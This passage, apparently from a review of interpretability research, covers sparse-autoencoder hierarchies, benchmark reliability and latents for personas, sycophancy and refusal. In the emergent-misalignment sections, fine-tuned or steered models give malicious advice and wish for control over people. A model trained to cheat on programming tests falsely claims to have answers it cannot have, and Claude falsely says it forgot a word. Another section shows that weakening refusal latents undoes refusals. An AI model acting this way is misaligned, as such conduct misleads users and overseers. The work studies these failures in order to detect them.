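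The strength of the effect depends on how the experimenter weights the levels. In a version with three levels, Bussmann and colleagues gave the full dictionary half the total weight instead of a third. Next-word predictions improved to match BatchTopK's, but absorption got worse. Using ten levels instead of five reduced absorption a little further but noticeably harmed predictions and made latents harder to describe. Nesting brought no clear benefit on models that play chess.

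Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Matryoshka dictionaries with a method that uses less compute to get several sizes from one training run. They ranked the latents of an ordinary dictionary by average squared strength and kept only the top ones. The Matryoshka dictionaries rebuilt activations better at every size, but the latents of the shortened dictionaries were easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues had found Matryoshka latents no harder to interpret than those of full BatchTopK dictionaries, so the disadvantage may depend on which dictionaries they are compared with.

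### How far to trust the benchmark

Most comparisons of this kind use SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. They applied it to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Their absorption test builds on the first-letter method, but it also counts cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction, and it works at every layer. Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight tests, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200, and their advantage grew with width. They did slightly worse on the older measures of reconstruction. (Karvonen is also one of the researchers behind the Matryoshka study.)

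The five tests were absorption and four others:

- Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can classify a labeled property, such as a person's profession.
- RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave others alone, such as its language.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing the latents for one corrects it.
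- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin found that SCR and TPP are poor measures of quality. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as dictionaries trained for longer. If the scores were accurate, this would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. He also built artificial activations from known features so that he could score a perfect dictionary, which scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP was also noisy. With 50 latents removed, the average TPP score of one standard Gemma dictionary was 0.094, and two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

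Chanin also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including some versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best with each seed. The benchmark is therefore little help with choices such as the number of levels.

So two of the five advantages that Karvonen and colleagues reported rest on tests that failed the audit. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, because it diagnoses one fault and does not measure overall quality. We therefore have no comparable estimate of its noise, but a drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, and a separate group has since found less absorption in Matryoshka dictionaries for GPT-2 small. There is good evidence that nesting reduces absorption of first letters, but weaker evidence for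 the broader claim that it separates concepts cleanly. None of these tests involves a value.

### When a parent is only a bystander

That separate group was Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), who also proposed a different design in *Tree SAE*. A Matryoshka dictionary has levels, but it does not record which latent belongs under which. Researchers usually infer this after training by checking whether the supposed parent is active on nearly all inputs where the child is. Cao and colleagues argue that this test, which they call activation coverage, is too weak.

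One reason is that a latent that is active very often covers almost any other latent. One latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but by the coverage test it was the parent of most of the latents with clear meanings. Another latent mainly responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and it perfectly covered three others. Two were narrower time latents, but the third responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on those words too, and the test counts any activity.

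Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect when the child latent is active and take its direction d* as the direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

where d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Both must point towards the concept for the score to be high. Suppose d* for honest medical answers lies halfway between the honesty and medicine directions. An honesty latent and a medicine latent each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. A latent for formal English might also be active on every one of these answers. If its direction is perpendicular to d*, it scores 0 as a parent, despite perfect coverage.

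The reconstruction condition is not enough on its own either. For a latent that responds to "Monday", the time latent was only the third closest to the probe direction, behind a latent for number prefixes that is active on "Mon" and "Poly". Coverage is needed to reject the prefix latent, which is too narrow to be the parent of the Monday latent.

The condition still applies to latents rather than to the model's features. The probe's training labels come from the child latent, so d* is the direction of whatever that latent detects. A child latent that is an artifact of training can still form a high-scoring pair with a parent.

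### Training the tree directly

A Tree SAE assigns each latent below the top level to a parent and sets the latent's strength to zero whenever that parent is inactive, which guarantees perfect coverage. The loss adds up the errors of successive levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the upper levels must reconstruct the activation without the child. Because the parent is active whenever the child is, an unrelated parent direction leaves a large error at those levels. Training periodically moves inactive children to parents with a large accumulated error.

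Cao and colleagues prove that, for one parent latent, one child latent and one concept, under this loss either both latents have directions close to the concept or only the parent learns it. The ordinary loss also allows a solution in which the parent is unrelated to the concept. The proof assumes that the two decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. This was true on average in a trained dictionary, but not for some pairs in the trained trees.

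On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either. To compare hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and trained a probe for each of their children. A parent-child pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had far more passing pairs, even when Cao and colleagues ignored the built-in tree and identified children by coverage alone. The test favours Tree SAEs because their loss encourages the property it measures, so the result shows that the training works as intended, but not that the model organises its concepts in the same tree. Tree SAEs also had more latents that were never active.

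*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a third design, intended to capture hierarchy, that builds a reconstruction step by step, fitting each new latent to what the earlier ones left over. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but more absorption and splitting than TopK.

### What a meaningful hierarchy would require

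*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements, based partly on older research on taxonomies. The table applies them to an honesty latent with children for medicine, law and code.

| Requirement | For the honesty latent and its children |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent stands for |
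| Hierarchical abstractness | Each child is more specific than the honesty latent |
| Sibling similarity | The children resemble one another |
| Activation implication | When a child is active, so is the honesty latent |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the honesty latent is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When the honesty latent is active, at least one child usually is too |
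| Conditional correlation | The honesty latent is stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

Hard absorption, the kind measured on first letters, violates activation implication. The correlation requirement detects a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as its child strengthens. For example, an honesty latent might activate strongly on a remark about the weather and weakly on a detailed diagnosis. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the latent's activation fell below a threshold would then flag honest medical answers.

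Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on image representations from three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B), so their results are only indirect evidence about values in text. They used 500,000 images to link latents, making one latent the parent of another if it was very likely to be active when the other was. They then scored the resulting graphs on another 500,000 images.

An ordinary TopK dictionary already contained a sensible hierarchy, covering about a third of its latents. The children were mostly more specific than their parents and resembled one another. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and parents were often active when none of their children were.

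The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues reduced hard absorption, but its child latents were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Another variant, which nests the number of active latents instead of the width, did better and was the only one to produce more than about three levels. Both still showed soft absorption. H-SAE, which uses a fixed, explicit tree, had parents and children active together as intended, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

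Some families were convincing. One had a latent for birds above a latent for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also covered angels. In another family, a latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this family to the shared word, since CLIP learns from images and captions together. A general latent for "fair" could similarly combine fair trials, fair prices and fair weather. A researcher who saw only the examples about trials and prices could mistake it for a value.

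### Does the hierarchy come from the model or the loss?

A nested loss rewards broad latents regardless of the model's structure, so finding a general honesty latent above several specific ones may show only that the training worked. As in any narrow dictionary, a slight similarity between separate directions can be enough to produce a general latent. If a model has three honesty directions with cosines of 0.1 between them, a single first-level latent along their average leaves an error of 0.60, while one along the medicine direction alone leaves 0.66. Bussmann and colleagues showed that nesting recovers a hierarchy that exists in artificial data, but they did not report a test on data without one.

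Defenders of nesting can answer that the ordinary loss is no more neutral. The proofs on absorption show that it penalises a general latent even when the model has a general feature, so a dictionary without such a latent is equally suspect. Grandien and colleagues also found hierarchy in ordinary TopK dictionaries, which is evidence that some of this structure exists without nesting. Their results for H-SAE suggest that imposing a tree does not make its contents sensible. The nested loss favours general latents, but what those latents represent depends on the activations.

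This reply is persuasive for hierarchies in general. It doesn't establish that any particular general latent reflects the model, which would take further tests.

One test would check whether the best first-level latents cover real groupings better than random ones. In the earlier example of honesty, kindness and fairness in each of medicine, law and code, a real grouping would be honesty in all three fields, and a random one might be honesty in medicine, kindness in law and fairness in code. If the model has one direction per value and one per field, a single latent along the average leaves an error of 0.67 for the real grouping and 1.33 for the random one. If the best first-level latents cover random groupings equally well, the loss is probably responsible for the groupings. For a Tree SAE, a researcher could also fix the parents at random before training and see whether the pairs score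 just as well. Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report a control of this kind. Grandien and colleagues compared their scores with those of randomly chosen latents and links, which tests the scores but not the training.

If subject fields have stronger directions than values, they dominate the grouping, as they did in the cosine comparison. The first level might then contain latents for medicine, law and code but none for honesty. Finding no general honesty latent at the first level is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general honesty feature.

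Interventions are the other kind of evidence, and Shi and colleagues hold that strong claims about a feature need them. In the example with cosines of 0.1, ablating the average direction would still remove 40% of the squared length of each separate honesty direction. Honesty could then decline in all three fields, as it would if the model had only one direction. A better test is to estimate the direction from medicine alone, by comparing honest and dishonest medical answers so that the topic cancels out, and then remove it while the model answers legal questions. This removes the whole honesty direction if the model has only one, but just 1% of the squared length of the legal direction if the model has three with cosines of 0.1. The test doesn't use the dictionary, so the training rule cannot affect the result.

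### One value at one level, several at the next

If a general honesty latent passes such tests, the number of honesty latents depends on how much of the dictionary is counted. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 36,864 latents in which the first 2,304 also work as a dictionary on their own, as do three longer initial portions of the list. A researcher might find one honesty latent among the first 2,304 and further ones for medicine, law and code in the full list. Both counts would be correct, because the general latent describes what honest answers have in common and the further ones describe how they differ.

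In a split dictionary, the latent for honesty in medicine carries the honesty direction, but in a nested dictionary the general honesty latent already supplies that direction, so the medical latent can carry only what is left. If what is left is just the topic of medicine, the model applies one kind of honesty to three topics, and that honesty should count as one value. If what is left changes how the model is honest, for example by making it more willing to state a poor prognosis plainly, honesty in medicine is a value of its own as well as a case of the general one. A researcher could test this by steering with the medical latent alone and checking whether the answers become more candid or only more medical.

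## Persona and sycophancy latents in dictionaries of language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns spelling, word categories and facts, which are easy to check. The best-known dictionary results on anything like a value are about personas. A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can take on, such as a polite assistant or a film villain. A villain is usually dishonest, cruel and lawless, so a single latent that controlled that persona would affect several values in many contexts.

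In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported a persona latent in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad examples from a narrow domain makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code.

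### From bad car advice to a toxic persona

Wang's team at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on any of the incorrect sets became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The team's misalignment score was the share of answers to 44 general prompts that a grading model judged malicious.

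To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million latents, with an L0 of 64, on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used the model as it was before chat training and text from its pretraining data, because they expected the relevant representations to form in pretraining. They then narrowed down the latents in four steps:

1. Run the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on the 44 prompts, and rank the latents by how much their average strength rose.
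2. Keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
3. Steer GPT-4o with each of them at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. For each of these, find the strongest steering that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 10 latents with the largest effect.

Adding any of the ten decoder directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less misaligned. Each latent's number in the table is its rank in step 1. The last column gives its rank when the researchers used the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts.

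| Latent | Name | Text that activates it | Rank on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by characters | 47 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | 795 |
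| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| 401 | Fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres | 573 |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews | 316 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Below 1,000 |

Steering with latent 10 had the strongest effect, although nine other latents had risen more. In web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen laughing about their attacks. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without morals. Its peak strength separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing.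 When steered with this latent, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character and wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The researchers also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen this latent. Steering the original model with it lowered the training loss on all the incorrect advice datasets and raised the loss on almost all the correct ones. A model can therefore get better at predicting bad advice by becoming more like this character, which also gives it the character's other traits. This is a plausible explanation of how training on bad advice about cars could affect what a model says about crime.

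### One persona or ten

Wang and colleagues compared the decoder directions of the ten latents to check whether they all represent the same concept. The directions were much more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they were not equivalent. The most similar were those of the four latents for kinds of sarcasm (89, 31, 55 and 340). All of these results come from one dictionary, so they can't show whether the four sarcasm latents would merge in a narrower dictionary or the toxic persona latent would split in a wider one.

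The number ten also depends on the search. If the search had used the fine-tuning examples as prompts, two of the ten latents would have been eliminated in the first round of selection. The search selects latents for their effect on a single misalignment score, so we should expect all ten to affect it. A better test of whether they are one thing is whether they cause the same misbehaviour.

Persona latents differ in the kinds of misbehaviour they produce. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal actions but did not make its answers less factually accurate, while steering with the sarcasm/satire latent did make them less accurate. The latent for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on how often answers were satirical or absurd. Fine-tuning on obviously bad advice mostly strengthened the latents for satire and sarcastic fiction, while fine-tuning on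 subtly bad advice strengthened the one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour matched the effect of steering with any single latent.

Deception is another exception. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The resulting model scored zero on the main misalignment measure, but it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent did not increase this behaviour, but steering with a separate latent for characters who deceive others did. If dishonesty were just part of the toxic persona, the toxic persona latent should have increased it too.

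The toxic persona latent can also be more active than usual without visible misbehaviour. Its activation rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues also took a model trained on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but the latent stayed above its original level. It may be useful as an early warning, as they suggest, but its activation alone does not determine how the model behaves.

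The ten latents may share a direction for bad character and differ in style or genre, or they may match ten separate features that point in similar directions. To tell these apart, a researcher could subtract the average of the ten decoder directions from each one and steer with what is left. If every pair had a cosine of 0.2, this would remove only 28% of each direction's squared length. If the misalignment still disappeared, the shared part would be responsible for it. If the remaining directions, sarcastic or villainous in style, each still produced a different kind of misalignment, the case for a single persona would be much weaker.

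Work that does not use a dictionary gives some support for a shared direction. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. Soligo and colleagues also used this method to find directions for specific kinds of misalignment. General and specific directions may both exist, as with the truth directions of Ying and colleagues.

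Steering strength is another reason for caution. In step 3, the added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. If the activation were made up of 64 equally strong latents with perpendicular directions, each would contribute 0.125 times its length, and the added vector would be about three times as strong as an average latent. Adding a vector this large also shifts the activation noticeably along any direction that overlaps with the latent's, so the result may include the effects of several related features.

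### Persona latents in four open models

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by comparing fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o. A latent could rise in that comparison because the advice was bad or because any fine-tuning changes it, so a rise after bad training isn't enough to show that the latent represents something bad. Researchers who had earlier studied emergent misalignment in two open models, Llama and Qwen, were surprised that many "misalignment" latents also rose after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. They tentatively suggested that chat training suppresses these latents and any further training partly undoes this, and a commenter agreed that this fit other results. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o does not seem to have this problem, since its change perfectly separated misaligned models from those trained on correct advice.

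Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, then compared the two versions of each model. If a latent rises by 0.5 after training on harmful advice and by 0.4 after training on good advice, only the difference of 0.1 counts.

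In each comparison, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious link to misalignment. They responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and role-play rose in all four models. Latents for refusals, empathetic language, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

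The researchers then chose about 30 latents per model by reading their descriptions and steered with each. They counted a latent as successful if steering with it produced misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The rates in the table are shares of misaligned answers, and the last column gives the highest rate after fine-tuning in any of the three fields.

| Model | Width | Latents tested | Successful | Best rate from steering | Best rate from fine-tuning |
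|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 131,000 | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

A summary in the study gives lower fine-tuning maxima for Llama and Qwen, but these don't match the study's results for the separate fields. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans.

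The researchers picked the latents for their suspicious descriptions, but only a fifth of them worked. The descriptions were still informative, because latents drawn at random from the same 200 almost never produced coherent misalignment, with an average best rate of 0.2% or less in each of the three models tested. How much a latent had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered.

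Several latents in each model could produce misalignment, in different forms. In Gemma 2, one led to fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another to strict rules about gender roles, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. Gemma 3 had the widest dictionary and the most successful latents, but this is not evidence of splitting, because Gemma 3 is also the largest model and Vetter and colleagues used only one width for each model.

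They also subtracted latents from the misaligned models, which comes closer to testing whether a persona has the same effect across contexts. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak persona reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the model trained on medical advice and from 27% to 6% in the one trained on security advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. Another latent, which responds to scenarios about AI colonising the world, was much weaker at causing misalignment, but subtracting it reduced misaligned answers to under 9% in all three models. The jailbreak persona's uneven effect suggests that the bad datasets don't all work by activating a single persona latent, since removing that latent should then have helped about equally in each case.

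These differences are suggestive, but each rate comes from eight questions, with 30 answers to each. The researchers also report each model's best result among several steering strengths, so the strengths may differ between the three models.

Strengthening latents whose activation had fallen worked just as well in some cases. Strengthening a Gemma 2 latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers in the medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%. Several quite different changes can probably restore the assistant's usual style, and its usual behaviour with it, so this result doesn't imply that polite uncertainty is the opposite of an evil persona. A large steering effect shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it.

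### Villains, domination and irony on the web

If persona latents exist before fine-tuning, they presumably reflect something in the pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues looked for likely sources by running one million web pages through the models and ranking the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 misalignment latents. The pages came from an open collection of material similar to the models' training data, which is not public.

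Some latents responded most strongly to descriptions of villains, often from fan sites. Others responded to stories of coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The pages that most strongly activated the sarcasm latents covered many unrelated subjects and shared only an ironic or mocking tone. For some latents, no subject accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages.

An evil persona latent may combine different things that often appear together, such as a kind of character, a wish for control and a tone of voice. A wider dictionary might have separate latents for sarcastic film reviews and sarcastic political blogs, even if the model has only one representation of sarcasm.

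The researchers then tested whether such pages can cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 pages that most strongly activated a latent strengthened that latent in 21 of 23 cases. They also lightly rewrote the pages as answers to questions, keeping the human wording, but models fine-tuned on these answers did not become coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

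The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs produced misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages. Pairs based on pages that activated a Gemma 3 latent also produced misaligned answers in Gemma 2. The content of the pages therefore matters, but so does either the form of the answers or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of teaching a new one.

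This fits a result from GPT-4o, where fine-tuning on flawed answers written by people hardly strengthened the toxic persona latent. The misalignment Wang and colleagues did see came mostly with incoherence. Neither result shows that villain stories created the latents. Showing this would require adding or removing such stories during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

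### Three widths of Claude 3 Sonnet

The two studies above used only one dictionary width per model. An older study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary were never active in a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

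They highlighted three latents related to sycophancy, meaning flattery or a tendency to tell people what they want to hear:

| Width | Latent | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Sycophantic praise | Lines of dialogue praising a master or emperor |
| 34 million | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | One person sharing another's experience |
| 34 million | Sarcastic praise | Mocking compliments in online comments |

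The team steered the model by setting the first of these to five times its highest normal strength. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", the steered model responded with extravagant praise. A direction they computed from a few labeled examples failed to steer the model in the same way, although they note that more examples might have helped.

In the table, neither of the wider dictionary's two sycophancy latents is clearly a child of the narrower dictionary's one. A person can say "me too" without flattering anyone, and sarcastic praise is insincere in a different way from flattery. The three latents are examples from a manual search, so their number doesn't measure splitting. Researchers who fit directions from labels also find separate directions for different kinds of sycophancy.

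The examples also differ from the behaviour that worries safety researchers, in which an assistant changes a correct answer to please a user. The dictionaries' training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with people. A latent learned from courtiers in film scripts may well affect an assistant's behaviour, as the steering suggests, but it may not be what makes the assistant agree with false claims.

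The narrowest dictionary also had a latent for openness and honesty. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, though it cannot. When they set the honesty latent to a high value, it answered accurately. This is a rare intervention on an honesty latent, but it involved a single prompt. Testing the unification claim would require intervening on the same latent when the model gives false medical, legal and programming answers.

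The team did find clear splitting elsewhere. A latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary became two in the dictionary with 4 million latents and eleven in the one with 34 million. The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the narrowest, including a group for earthquakes.

Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had their own latent, while rare ones gained latents only in wider dictionaries, if at all. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For example, an element mentioned once in five million tokens would probably lack its own latent in the dictionaries with 1 million and 4 million latents but have one in the dictionary with 34 million.

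If values follow the same rule, a latent for honesty in general would appear long before one for honesty about shipping law as dictionaries widen. The narrow latent would appear later because shipping law is rare in the text, so the delay would not be evidence that the model treats honesty differently there. If the latent were absent, that would not be evidence that the model lacks such a representation. For example, Claude could list every London borough, but even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

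### What a broad effect leaves open

Templeton and colleagues did not trace any of their sycophancy latents to possible children in a dictionary of another width. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues could not do this for persona latents, because they had dictionaries of only one width for each model. The closest example for an abstract trait is a latent for inner conflict. Templeton and colleagues collected its nearest neighbors from all three of their dictionaries and found regions for weighing trade-offs, conflicting principles and emotional struggle. The regions did not separate into clean groups, and the team did not test whether they had different effects.

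The steering experiments show that a single latent, at one width, can change a model's behaviour on many unrelated questions. They don't show that the persona is one unit, because a split persona could produce the same result. A wide dictionary could split toxicity by style (war stories, sexist jokes and jailbreaks), just as it split honesty by field in the earlier example, so that each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the toxicity direction. Steering with any one of the three would then push the model towards toxicity 71% as strongly as steering with the direction itself. Each could therefore look like a general toxic persona, and a researcher who found only one would miss the split.

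When steering a language model, Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a latent well above its normal range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because they changed only one latent at a time, when several related ones would usually be active together. If so, the latents they steered with were parts of larger groups.

To trace a persona, researchers could train dictionaries of several widths on the same model, look for related latents by stitching, and also check which latents are active on the same text. They would then steer with each possible child of the toxic persona latent on questions outside that child's usual subject. If the latent for war stories made the model recommend fraud as readily as the latent for jailbreaks did, even after the researchers removed the parts specific to each style, the two would probably share one representation of bad character. If one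 made the model violent and the other only dishonest, calling both the toxic persona would hide a real difference.

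## Interventions on refusal latents across kinds of harm

To test for "one effect" more directly than by steering with a single persona latent, researchers can find the latents behind a disposition separately in each context, intervene on those from one context, and measure the result in another. They have come closest to doing this with refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline some requests. Refusal is a behaviour and not a value, but it is convenient to test because public datasets already sort harmful requests into categories, which can serve as contexts, and it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has refused.

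### Latents from one context, questions from another

Suppose researchers find the latents that matter most for honesty in medicine, law and code. They turn off one field's latents at a time and count how many honest answers in each field become dishonest. The invented percentages below show what they would expect if the model had one shared disposition, a separate one for each field, or a shared core with inputs specific to each field.

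| The model has | Latents turned off | Medicine | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared disposition | Found in medicine | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | Found in law | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | Found in code | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Separate dispositions | Found in medicine | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| | Found in law | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| | Found in code | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| A shared core with specific inputs | Found only in medicine | 50% | 5% | 5% |
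| | Found only in law | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| | Found only in code | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| | Found in all three | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a shared core, some latents respond to reasons for honesty that are specific to one field, and they activate a common group of latents that makes the answer honest. Turning off all the latents that matter in medicine would affect every field, because they include the common ones, and the model would appear to have one shared disposition. Turning off only the field-specific latents would make the dispositions look separate. Researchers therefore have to test the two groups separately and check whether turning off the field-specific latents makes the common ones less active.

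These experiments also need to test each group of latents on questions from its own field. If turning off the medical latents does not change medical answers, then seeing no change in legal answers is not evidence that legal refusals depend on different latents. Turning off random latents is another useful control, because it shows how many answers change regardless of which latents are turned off.

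### Seven kinds of harm

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a form of this test on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. For each category, they selected the latents with the largest estimated effect on refusal. They called latents that appeared in all seven selections common and the rest specific. Gemma had seven common latents and Llama had ten.

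Intervening on the common latents reduced refusals in every category, and by much more than intervening on latents specific to another category. The common latents also had a larger effect than the latents specific to the category itself, which Yeo and colleagues had not expected. In Llama, the specific latents had little effect by themselves.

The experiment's design partly explains the last result. While testing one group of latents, the researchers held the other group at its original values. This isolates each group's direct effect but blocks any effect the specific latents have through the common ones. If the specific latents work mainly by activating the common ones, they would look weak in this test even in their own category.

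A further experiment tested that route by turning down the specific latents and measuring the activity of the common ones and the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. As a control, the researchers did the same with random groups containing 100 times as many latents. The table gives averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Latents turned down | Fall in activity of common latents | Fall in probability of "I" |
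|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Specific | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Specific | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the specific latents help to activate the common ones, as they would in a shared core with specific inputs. About half of the common latents' activity remained, so they probably have other inputs too. The control is weaker than its size suggests, because most latents are inactive on any given prompt, and turning down an inactive latent changes nothing. The averages also don't show whether turning down the latents specific to fraud would lower the common latents' activity on a request about violence, in which case they would not be specific inputs.

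"Specific" here loosely describes any latent missing from at least one of the seven selections. Yeo and colleagues note that several categories share some of these latents, which respond to violence, legal terms or consequences. They suggest that the model may move from harm to legality, then consequences, and finally refusal.

The search may also have been biased towards finding a shared core, because the researchers considered only latents whose decoder directions were close to a general refusal direction. They acknowledge that this could miss relevant latents. A kind of refusal that used a very different direction would probably not have appeared in the results.

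Yeo and colleagues interpret the common latents as refusal and the specific ones as concepts of harm. But a latent for harmfulness in general would also appear in all seven selections, so this rule would count it as refusal. To distinguish general harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases where a model classifies a request as harmful but does not refuse it, or refuses a request it classifies as harmless.

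### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about "strangling" options (a trading strategy). They compared the model's activations on these requests with its activations when it refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, as usual.

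Zhao and colleagues found that at the last token of the user's request, the model's activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not it refused them. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, its activations for refused requests were similar whether or not the requests were harmful. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

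In Llama 3, adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each, it refused 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Someone who measured only refusals might conclude that both directions carry the same disposition. (In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.)

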